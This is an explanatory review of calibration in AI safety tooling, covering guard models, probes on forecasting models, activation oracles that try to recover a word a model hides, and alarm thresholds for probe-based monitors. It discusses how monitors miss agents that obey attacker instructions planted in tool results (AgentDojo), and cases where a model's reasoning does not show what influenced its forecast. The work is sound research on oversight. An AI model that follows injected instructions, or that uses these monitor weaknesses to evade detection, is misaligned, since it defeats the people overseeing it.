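A guard model is a classifier, usually a fine-tuned language model, that flags harmful text. It can check a user's prompt before a chatbot answers, or the chatbot's response before the user sees it. Most guard models write a verdict such as "safe" or "unsafe", and a softmax over the logits of those two words gives the probability of each.

In *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested nine open guard models on 12 public datasets. The models' average ECE ranged from 14.4% to 28.5% for prompts and from 11.4% to 28.0% for responses. On one set of prompts, Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with over 90% confidence, and their ECEs ranged from about 20% to 29%.

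On jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety training, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. If both figures describe the same verdicts, overconfidence can explain at most 13.4 points of the ECE. F1 is 2TP/(2TP + errors), where TP is the number of harmful prompts that WildGuard flags, so an F1 of 92.8% means about 0.155 errors for each flagged harmful prompt and an error rate of at most 13.4%. Overconfident bins cannot add more than the error rate to ECE, because confidence never exceeds 1. The remaining ECE, more than 21 points, must come from predictions that were right more often than WildGuard's confidence implied.

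Liu and colleagues also tried to recalibrate the models by fitting a temperature for each one on XSTest, a small dataset, and applying it to the other datasets. Llama-Guard's ECE on XSTest fell from 20.5% to 9.4%, but no model's average ECE fell by more than 3.3 points, and MD-Judge's rose from 11.4% to 14.5%.

One reason is that many of the errors had little to do with sharpness. On a set of harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark, Llama-Guard's ECE was 68.1%, which means it confidently labelled many of them safe. The fitted temperature lowered the ECE only to 66.7%, because softening can at best reduce the confidence in a wrong verdict to 50% and never reverses the verdict.

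Contextual calibration, which they also tested, shifts the verdicts instead. It gives the guard model a blank prompt, records the probability of each verdict, then divides later probabilities by these values and rescales them. With two verdicts, this subtracts the blank prompt's logit from every later logit. It is therefore Platt scaling with a = 1 and an offset that needs no labelled data.

WildGuard gives a blank prompt a 99.5% probability of being safe, so the correction is large and lowers a 99% probability of safety to about 33%. WildGuard's ECE fell from 6.3% to 0.1% on the HarmBench requests but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset. On a dataset of harmful requests, pushing every verdict toward "unsafe" gives an almost perfect ECE, regardless of the effect on harmless prompts.

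The audit also found that the models react to the prompt when they should be judging the response. When Liu and colleagues asked Llama-Guard 3 to judge a blank response, it gave a 63% probability of being safe after harmless prompts and 16% after harmful ones. Such errors can cause miscalibration without any sharpening. The audit shows that guard models are miscalibrated, but it does not compare training methods, so it cannot show how much of the miscalibration comes from sharpening.

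### A guard model that scores the text

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer guard model, LLaDA-Guard, built from a language model that learns to fill in hidden words. LLaDA-Guard hides some of the words in a text and calculates their log probability twice, first when told that the text is unsafe and then when told that it is safe. Subtracting the second log probability from the first gives the logit of "unsafe".

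This conversion assumes that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only 10% of texts are unsafe, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Evidence that would give a text a 90% probability of being unsafe under equal odds then gives it only 50%. A deployed system that receives few unsafe texts would therefore need an offset, even if the model had learned both kinds of text perfectly.

The table compares LLaDA-Guard with five other models. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a model ranks unsafe texts above safe ones. The AUPRC and F1 figures are averages over six datasets. The other three columns also cover a seventh dataset, made up only of harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as a question about killing mosquitoes.

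| Guard model | AUPRC | F1 | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard | 92.7% | 84.9% | 8.8% | 0.085 | 0.33 |
| Llama-Guard 3 | 87.3% | 78.1% | 9.5% | 0.098 | 0.47 |
| WildGuard | 92.7% | 84.8% | 10.9% | 0.104 | 0.48 |
| NemoGuard | 90.6% | 83.2% | 12.6% | 0.104 | 0.50 |
| Llama-Guard 4 | 84.1% | 75.8% | 12.7% | 0.127 | 1.69 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 94.1% | 82.8% | 13.8% | 0.113 | 0.48 |

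Qwen3Guard ranks texts best but has the highest ECE of the six, so a strong classifier can have unreliable confidence. Llama-Guard 4 and NemoGuard have almost the same ECE, but Llama-Guard 4's log loss is more than three times as high and exceeds the 0.69 that a model would get by always answering 50%. Llama-Guard 4 must have given some wrong verdicts probabilities extremely close to 1, which ECE hardly reflects.

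Lek and colleagues also measured the share of all texts that each model misclassified with over 90% confidence. These are the errors most likely to pass a confidence cut-off. The rate was low for LLaDA-Guard and substantially higher for Qwen3Guard. The paper plots these rates but does not tabulate them.

LLaDA-Guard is better calibrated on average, but it had the lowest ECE on only one of the seven datasets. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, its ECE was 16.0%, compared with 7.1% for Llama-Guard 3.

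Lek and colleagues attribute the overconfidence of other guard models to training on a single verdict word, which lets a model rely on a few suspicious phrases. In one demonstration, they revealed prompts a little at a time, and several models jumped from low to near-certain probabilities when a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared. LLaDA-Guard's probability changed more gradually.

This explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not test it, because the guard models differ in their base models and training data as well as their objectives. Lek and colleagues also had LLaDA-Guard predict the verdict word directly, which lowered AUPRC and F1, but they did not report calibration for this version. It also used the same trained weights, so the training objective did not change. Isolating the cause would require training the same base model on the same texts with each objective,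 then comparing ECE and log loss.

### Probes on a forecasting model

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while it processes text. It can estimate whether an answer is correct without asking the model how confident it is.

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on EF-8B, a model that answers open-ended questions about future events and states a probability that its answer is right. Its developers trained it with a form of RLVR. On 3,020 test forecasts, the probe had an ECE of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Both were almost equally good at ranking forecasts, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, respectively.

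EF-8B was overconfident at high probabilities. Answers with a stated confidence of 93% were right 70% of the time, and those with 75% were right 44% of the time. Its confidence was nearly calibrated below 50%.

The power transformation cannot produce this pattern from calibrated forecasts. It never moves a probability across 50%, so it could not have turned 44% into 75%. It would also have made the probabilities below 50% too low. Reinforcement learning may still have inflated the model's confidence in another way, but the comparison with the probe does not test this.

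The comparison also favours the probe, because the probe was trained on labelled outcomes and the stated confidence was not recalibrated. The two had nearly the same AUROC, so ordinary recalibration might have removed much of the difference in ECE.

Sarfati and colleagues made a fairer comparison on competition maths problems. They reproduced DCPO, the training method that rewards correct answers and accurate confidence separately, and recalibrated the resulting model's stated confidence. This gave an ECE of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143. The probe still ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.929 against 0.865 for the best alternative. On the original Qwen3-8B, the probe was better on both measures.

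A probe can be overconfident even when it ranks forecasts well. On EF-8B, this was true of probes that gave more weight to some words than others. Probes based on how activations vary together ranked forecasts equally well and were much better calibrated. A probe's calibration therefore needs its own test on new cases. Even the best probe's ECE rose to 0.140 on questions drawn from Al Jazeera's news coverage, although the ECE of the stated confidence was higher, at 0.178.

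The probes' advantage over stated confidence was larger for two GLM models not specially trained in forecasting. The probes had ECEs of 0.054 and 0.102, against 0.287 and 0.255 for stated confidence. They also had higher AUROCs, but some of the text they read already contained the model's answer or probability. After Sarfati and colleagues removed those cases, the smaller model's improvement in AUROC was no longer distinguishable from chance, while the larger model's remained.

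### What sampling and reasoning change

Two other experiments on these forecasting models bear more directly on sharpening. In the first, Sarfati and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words, and drew ten answers to each of 296 questions at each temperature. As the temperature rose from 0.2 to about 1.6, the share of answers that matched the most common one fell from 66% to 30%, but EF-8B's average stated confidence stayed near 50% and its accuracy stayed near 37%.

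The second experiment compared the answers a larger model, EF-32B, gave when made to answer immediately with those it gave after reasoning. On about two-thirds of the questions, reasoning made the leading answer more probable. When the immediate answer was wrong, reasoning corrected it only 4% of the time and settled on the same wrong answer 72% of the time. Overall accuracy rose by 1.9 points.

Reasoning can therefore sharpen a model's answer probabilities with only a small gain in accuracy. The stated confidence again hardly changed. Its values with and without reasoning had a rank correlation of 0.90, with no systematic shift up or down. Studies of how sharpening affects users thus need to specify whether users see the answer probability or the stated confidence, because the probability can change while the stated number stays the same.

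### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. Developers hope to use oracles to find information that a model conceals. An oracle normally answers in plain text, which does not indicate how likely the answer is to be right.

In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested four oracles on models that had learned a secret word and would hint at it without naming it. The oracle had to identify the word from the model's activations. There were 20 possible words and 6,000 test cases per oracle, and the exact answer was always known.

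For one of their confidence measures, Torrielli and colleagues asked the oracle the same question 20 times and calculated the share of samples that gave the most common answer. They varied the sampling temperature, which changes sharpness while keeping the model and the questions fixed. The table gives the results for two oracles.

| Sampling temperature | Qwen3-8B accuracy | Qwen3-8B ECE | Qwen3.6-27B accuracy | Qwen3.6-27B ECE |
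|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41.9% | 33.4% | 23.3% | 47.9% |
| 0.5 | 42.4% | 19.3% | 23.1% | 32.7% |
| 0.7 | 41.4% | 9.7% | 23.0% | 21.8% |
| 1.0 | 40.2% | 5.7% | 22.5% | 14.7% |
| 1.5 | 36.7% | 8.3% | 20.6% | 10.3% |

Lowering the temperature makes the samples agree more often but barely improves the accuracy of the most common answer. For Qwen3-8B, lowering the temperature from 1.0 to 0.3 raised accuracy by less than two points and ECE by almost 28. This is good evidence that sharpening caused most of the miscalibration at the low temperatures.

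Sharpening explains only part of the miscalibration. At a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's word probabilities unchanged, Qwen3.6-27B still had an ECE of 14.7%. Its calibration was best at a temperature of 2.0, so softening corrected an error already present in the original model. Qwen3-8B was best calibrated at 1.0, so a temperature that works for one oracle may be wrong for another.

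Torrielli and colleagues use a few labelled secret words to choose the temperature, adjusting it until the average agreement between samples equals the accuracy on those words. With five words, the ECE on the others came close to the best value they had found. Without labels, they recommend a temperature of 1.0.

Sharpening worsens log loss even more. Qwen3-8B's log loss rose from 0.50 at a temperature of 1.0 to 2.64 at 0.3. The size of this increase depends on clipping, because 20 identical wrong answers give a confidence of 1, which would otherwise make the log loss infinite.

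Asking the oracles to state their confidence as a number worked badly for all four. The one built from Gemma-2-9B wrote "100" almost every time but was right in only 21.7% of cases, so its ECE was 78.3%. Its AUROC was 0.50. On Qwen3.6-27B, stated confidence was higher on average for wrong answers than for right ones.

The oracles' output probabilities contained some information about their accuracy that their written replies did not. When Torrielli and colleagues gave the oracles five confidence labels from "very low" to "very high", the most likely label was almost always "very high". But the probability of that label varied from case to case, and on Qwen3-8B it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81.

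Always writing the most likely label is the limiting case of sharpening because it gives that label a probability of 1. Here it made nearly every case look the same, and recalibrating the written label could not recover the differences between cases.

If an auditor can list the possible answers, scoring every candidate works better than either method. On Qwen3-8B, choosing among the 20 words raised accuracy from 41.4% to 64.6% and gave an AUROC of 0.94. With free-text answers, probability often went to generic words such as "secret" or "password" instead. But an auditor looking for an unknown hidden objective usually has no such list and no labelled examples for tuning the temperature.

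### Why an alarm needs 59 negative cases

A monitor built on a probe often needs a threshold for raising an alarm. Its developers can set a limit on false alarms and choose the threshold using cases known to be safe, called negatives. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, calculates how many negatives this requires.

The strictest threshold the data can supply is the highest score among the sampled negatives (safe cases). Suppose 5% of all negatives would score above some level. The chance that a sample of m independent negatives contains none of these is 0.95^m. If it contains none, the threshold could lie below that level and allow more false alarms than intended. To support a 5% limit on the false alarm rate with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%. It is 5.1% with 58 negatives and 4.8% with 59, so at least 59 are needed.

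The general formula for the number of negatives is m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α), where α is the limit on false alarms and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. With δ at 5%, a 10% limit requires 29 negatives and a 1% limit requires 299. These are the minimums for setting any threshold. The developers need 93 negatives to use the second-highest score as the threshold at a 5% limit, which lets the monitor detect more real problems.

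The negatives also have to be independent. Suppose an AI agent makes ten attempts at a safe task, and the monitor scores each attempt with a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If users care about interruptions per task, the developers have to count tasks and use the highest score from each one, so that ten attempts at one safe task count as one negative.

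Gao applied these rules to four monitoring problems. The monitors used both activations and the visible text for the first two problems, and activations alone for the other two. Detection means the monitor raised an alarm when the event it was meant to predict occurred.

| What the monitor predicts | AUROC | Detection at 5% limit | False alarms | Detection at 10% limit | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
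| Whether a prompt is high-stakes | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Whether a model will refuse a request | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| Whether an agent will follow a malicious instruction | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
| Whether a web agent will fail its task | 0.874 | No threshold | – | No threshold | – |

The first monitor stayed far below its 5% limit, but it detected fewer positives as a result. Gao had only 69 negatives for setting the threshold, so the threshold had to be the highest score among them. The last problem had 23 independent negatives, too few even for a 10% limit, so the monitor had no valid threshold despite its fairly high AUROC.

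The third problem uses AgentDojo, a benchmark in which tool call results contain instructions from an attacker. A different probe on the same activations reached an AUROC of 0.92 for individual attempts, but at the 5% limit it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the attacker. AUROC covers the whole ranking, whereas an alarm with few false positives depends on the highest-scoring safe cases. If a few safe cases score higher than most unsafe ones, AUROC can stay high while the alarm misses most of the unsafe cases.

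At the 10% limit, the monitor raised false alarms in 14 of 75 cases with safe attempts (18.7%). The formula had enough negative cases, and a count this high would have only about a 0.2% chance if the test cases resembled those used to set the threshold, so Gao concludes that they did not. The test also had 38 positive cases, below the planned minimum of 40, so its detection estimates are less certain than intended.

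The problems in these results are overlapping scores, too few negatives and a change in the data. The results are not evidence that sharpening did damage, because Gao's thresholds depend only on the order of the scores.

### How "Trust or Escalate" chooses a cut-off

Developers also use language models to judge which of two answers people would prefer. A judge's confidence should match how often it agrees with human labels. In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) have a cheap model judge first. If its confidence is below a fitted cut-off, the comparison goes to a stronger model. If the strongest model is not confident enough either, the system gives no judgement.

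For a single judge, the method works as follows:

1. Collect comparisons with human labels. Most of the experiments used 500.
2. Choose a limit α on disagreement with the labels and an accepted chance δ of exceeding it.
3. Start with a very high cut-off, such as 0.999, and count how many of the accepted judgements disagree with people.
4. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the true disagreement rate. If the bound is at most α, lower the cut-off and repeat.
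5. Stop when the bound exceeds α, and use the last cut-off that passed.

Suppose the limit is 10% disagreement and δ is also 10%. If one cut-off accepts 200 judgements with 12 disagreements, the observed rate is 6% and the upper bound is about 8.8%, so the cut-off passes. If a lower cut-off accepts 300 judgements with 27 disagreements, the observed rate of 9% is within the limit, but the upper bound is about 11.5%, so the search stops. Even with no disagreements, a cut-off has to accept at least 22 judgements to pass.

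Jung and colleagues compared this method with two simpler ones. One treats GPT-4's confidence as accurate, so it uses a cut-off of 0.90 for a target of 90% agreement. The other fits the cut-off to the labels but uses the observed disagreement rate instead of the upper bound. The table shows how often each method met its target in 1,000 random splits of the data into labelled and test cases. Coverage is the share of comparisons that the system judged.

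| Method | Summaries, 90% target: success | Coverage | Chatbot answers, 85% target: success | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, confidence at face value | 42.0% | 89.6% | 0.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-4, observed rate | 47.5% | 57.7% | 54.4% | 60.9% |
| Full method with three judges | 90.8% | 55.7% | 91.0% | 63.2% |

When GPT-4 compared chatbot answers, a fixed confidence cut-off of 0.85 let through more errors than its users would expect. If GPT-4's confidence had been calibrated, the accepted judgements would have agreed with people more than 85% of the time on average. The cut-off accepted 95.2% of the comparisons, but GPT-4 agreed with people on only about 78% of all comparisons. Agreement among the accepted judgements therefore could not have exceeded about 82%, even if every rejected judgement had been wrong.

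The experiment does not show why the confidence was too high, but an earlier comparison in the paper offers a clue. Jung and colleagues gave the judge several sets of example preferences, each imitating a different human annotator, and averaged the resulting probabilities. This reduced GPT-4's ECE from 0.217 to 0.095 on one set of chatbot answers. The ECE still fell to 0.113 when they replaced the example labels with random ones.

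Most of the improvement in ECE therefore did not depend on learning what people prefer. Averaging probabilities from different prompts usually makes them less extreme, which would improve an overconfident judge's calibration. But the averages also ranked the judgements better, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of making the probabilities less extreme.

### When higher confidence does not mean more agreement

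The search assumes that agreement usually rises with confidence. Jin, Tao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement*, using the original data and 500 further examples. With GPT-4 as the judge, agreement did not always rise from one confidence bin to the next, whether confidence came from the judge's own probabilities or from the averages over imitated annotators.

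Some reversals would occur by chance. With 500 examples split equally among ten bins and a true agreement rate of 80%, each bin's observed rate would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. A real reversal matters more, because recalibration that preserves the order of the scores cannot correct it.

A reversal does not by itself invalidate Jung and colleagues' guarantee for a single judge, as long as they fix the list of cut-offs in advance. The search moves down the list and stops at the first cut-off that fails. It can end at a cut-off with too much disagreement only if it wrongly passed the first such cut-off, and the upper bound limits the chance of this to δ. A reversal is more likely to reduce coverage. If the most confident judgements are unusually poor, the search may stop at once and never reach better judgements made with less confidence.

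Jin and colleagues replace the confidence formula with a small neural network. They run the judge with many sets of example preferences and give the network all the resulting probabilities. They train it to score judgements that agree with people at least a chosen margin above those that disagree. They report that this ranks judgements better and meets the agreement target more often.

The improvement requires extra computation because the judge has to run once for every set of examples used, and five imitated annotators with five examples each give 155 possible sets. The network learns to rank judgements, which does not by itself make its output a calibrated probability, so the labelled cut-off is still necessary.

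### What human reviewers receive

Sending uncertain cases to a person reduces errors only if the person can resolve them. Jung and colleagues collected three to five human labels for each chatbot comparison in a set. Annotators agreed less on the comparisons that the researchers' system declined to judge, where an average of 81.5% chose the majority's answer, compared with 90.2% on those it judged.

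The system was therefore sending reviewers the cases that people also found harder. This is sensible, but a single reviewer would still disagree with the majority in nearly a fifth of these cases. The true rate of disagreement is probably somewhat higher, because each annotator's own vote counted toward the majority. Calculations that treat every reviewed case as correct, as the hospital example did, underestimate the remaining errors.

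A monitor can also keep its overall false-alarm rate within the limit while sending one team of reviewers far more false alarms than it expected. With the limit set at 5%, one of Gao's monitors for AgentDojo had an overall rate of 2.7%, but the rate was 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack. This is a small sample, with only two false alarms, both from Slack tasks.

Reviewers may read a model's reasoning as well as its confidence. Sarfati and colleagues tested whether that reasoning shows which evidence affected a forecast. They removed one news article at a time from EF-8B's prompt and compared the new forecasts and reasoning with the originals. The stated probability changed by more than five percentage points in 460 cases, and in 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs on the same prompt.

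Each probability was an average of only three runs, so some of the changes may have been due to chance. But the output of a probe on the model's activations shifted in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of the 107 cases, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A reviewer who saw only the reasoning would have seen no sign of the removed article's influence.

EF-8B cited misleading evidence more often. When the researchers added a fabricated article to each of 489 prompts, the model changed its forecast and cited the article in 81.2% of cases, and changed its forecast without mentioning the article in only 2.5%. A reviewer could therefore usually see what had influenced the forecast, but would have to check the article to discover that it was false.

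These studies compare confidence with outcomes or human labels. They do not test how reviewers use the numbers, such as whether someone who sees "93%" on answers that are right 70% of the time would notice the overconfidence or check fewer answers. Researchers could test this by showing two groups of reviewers the same answers, with the original confidence for one group and a sharpened version for the other, and counting the errors each group accepts.
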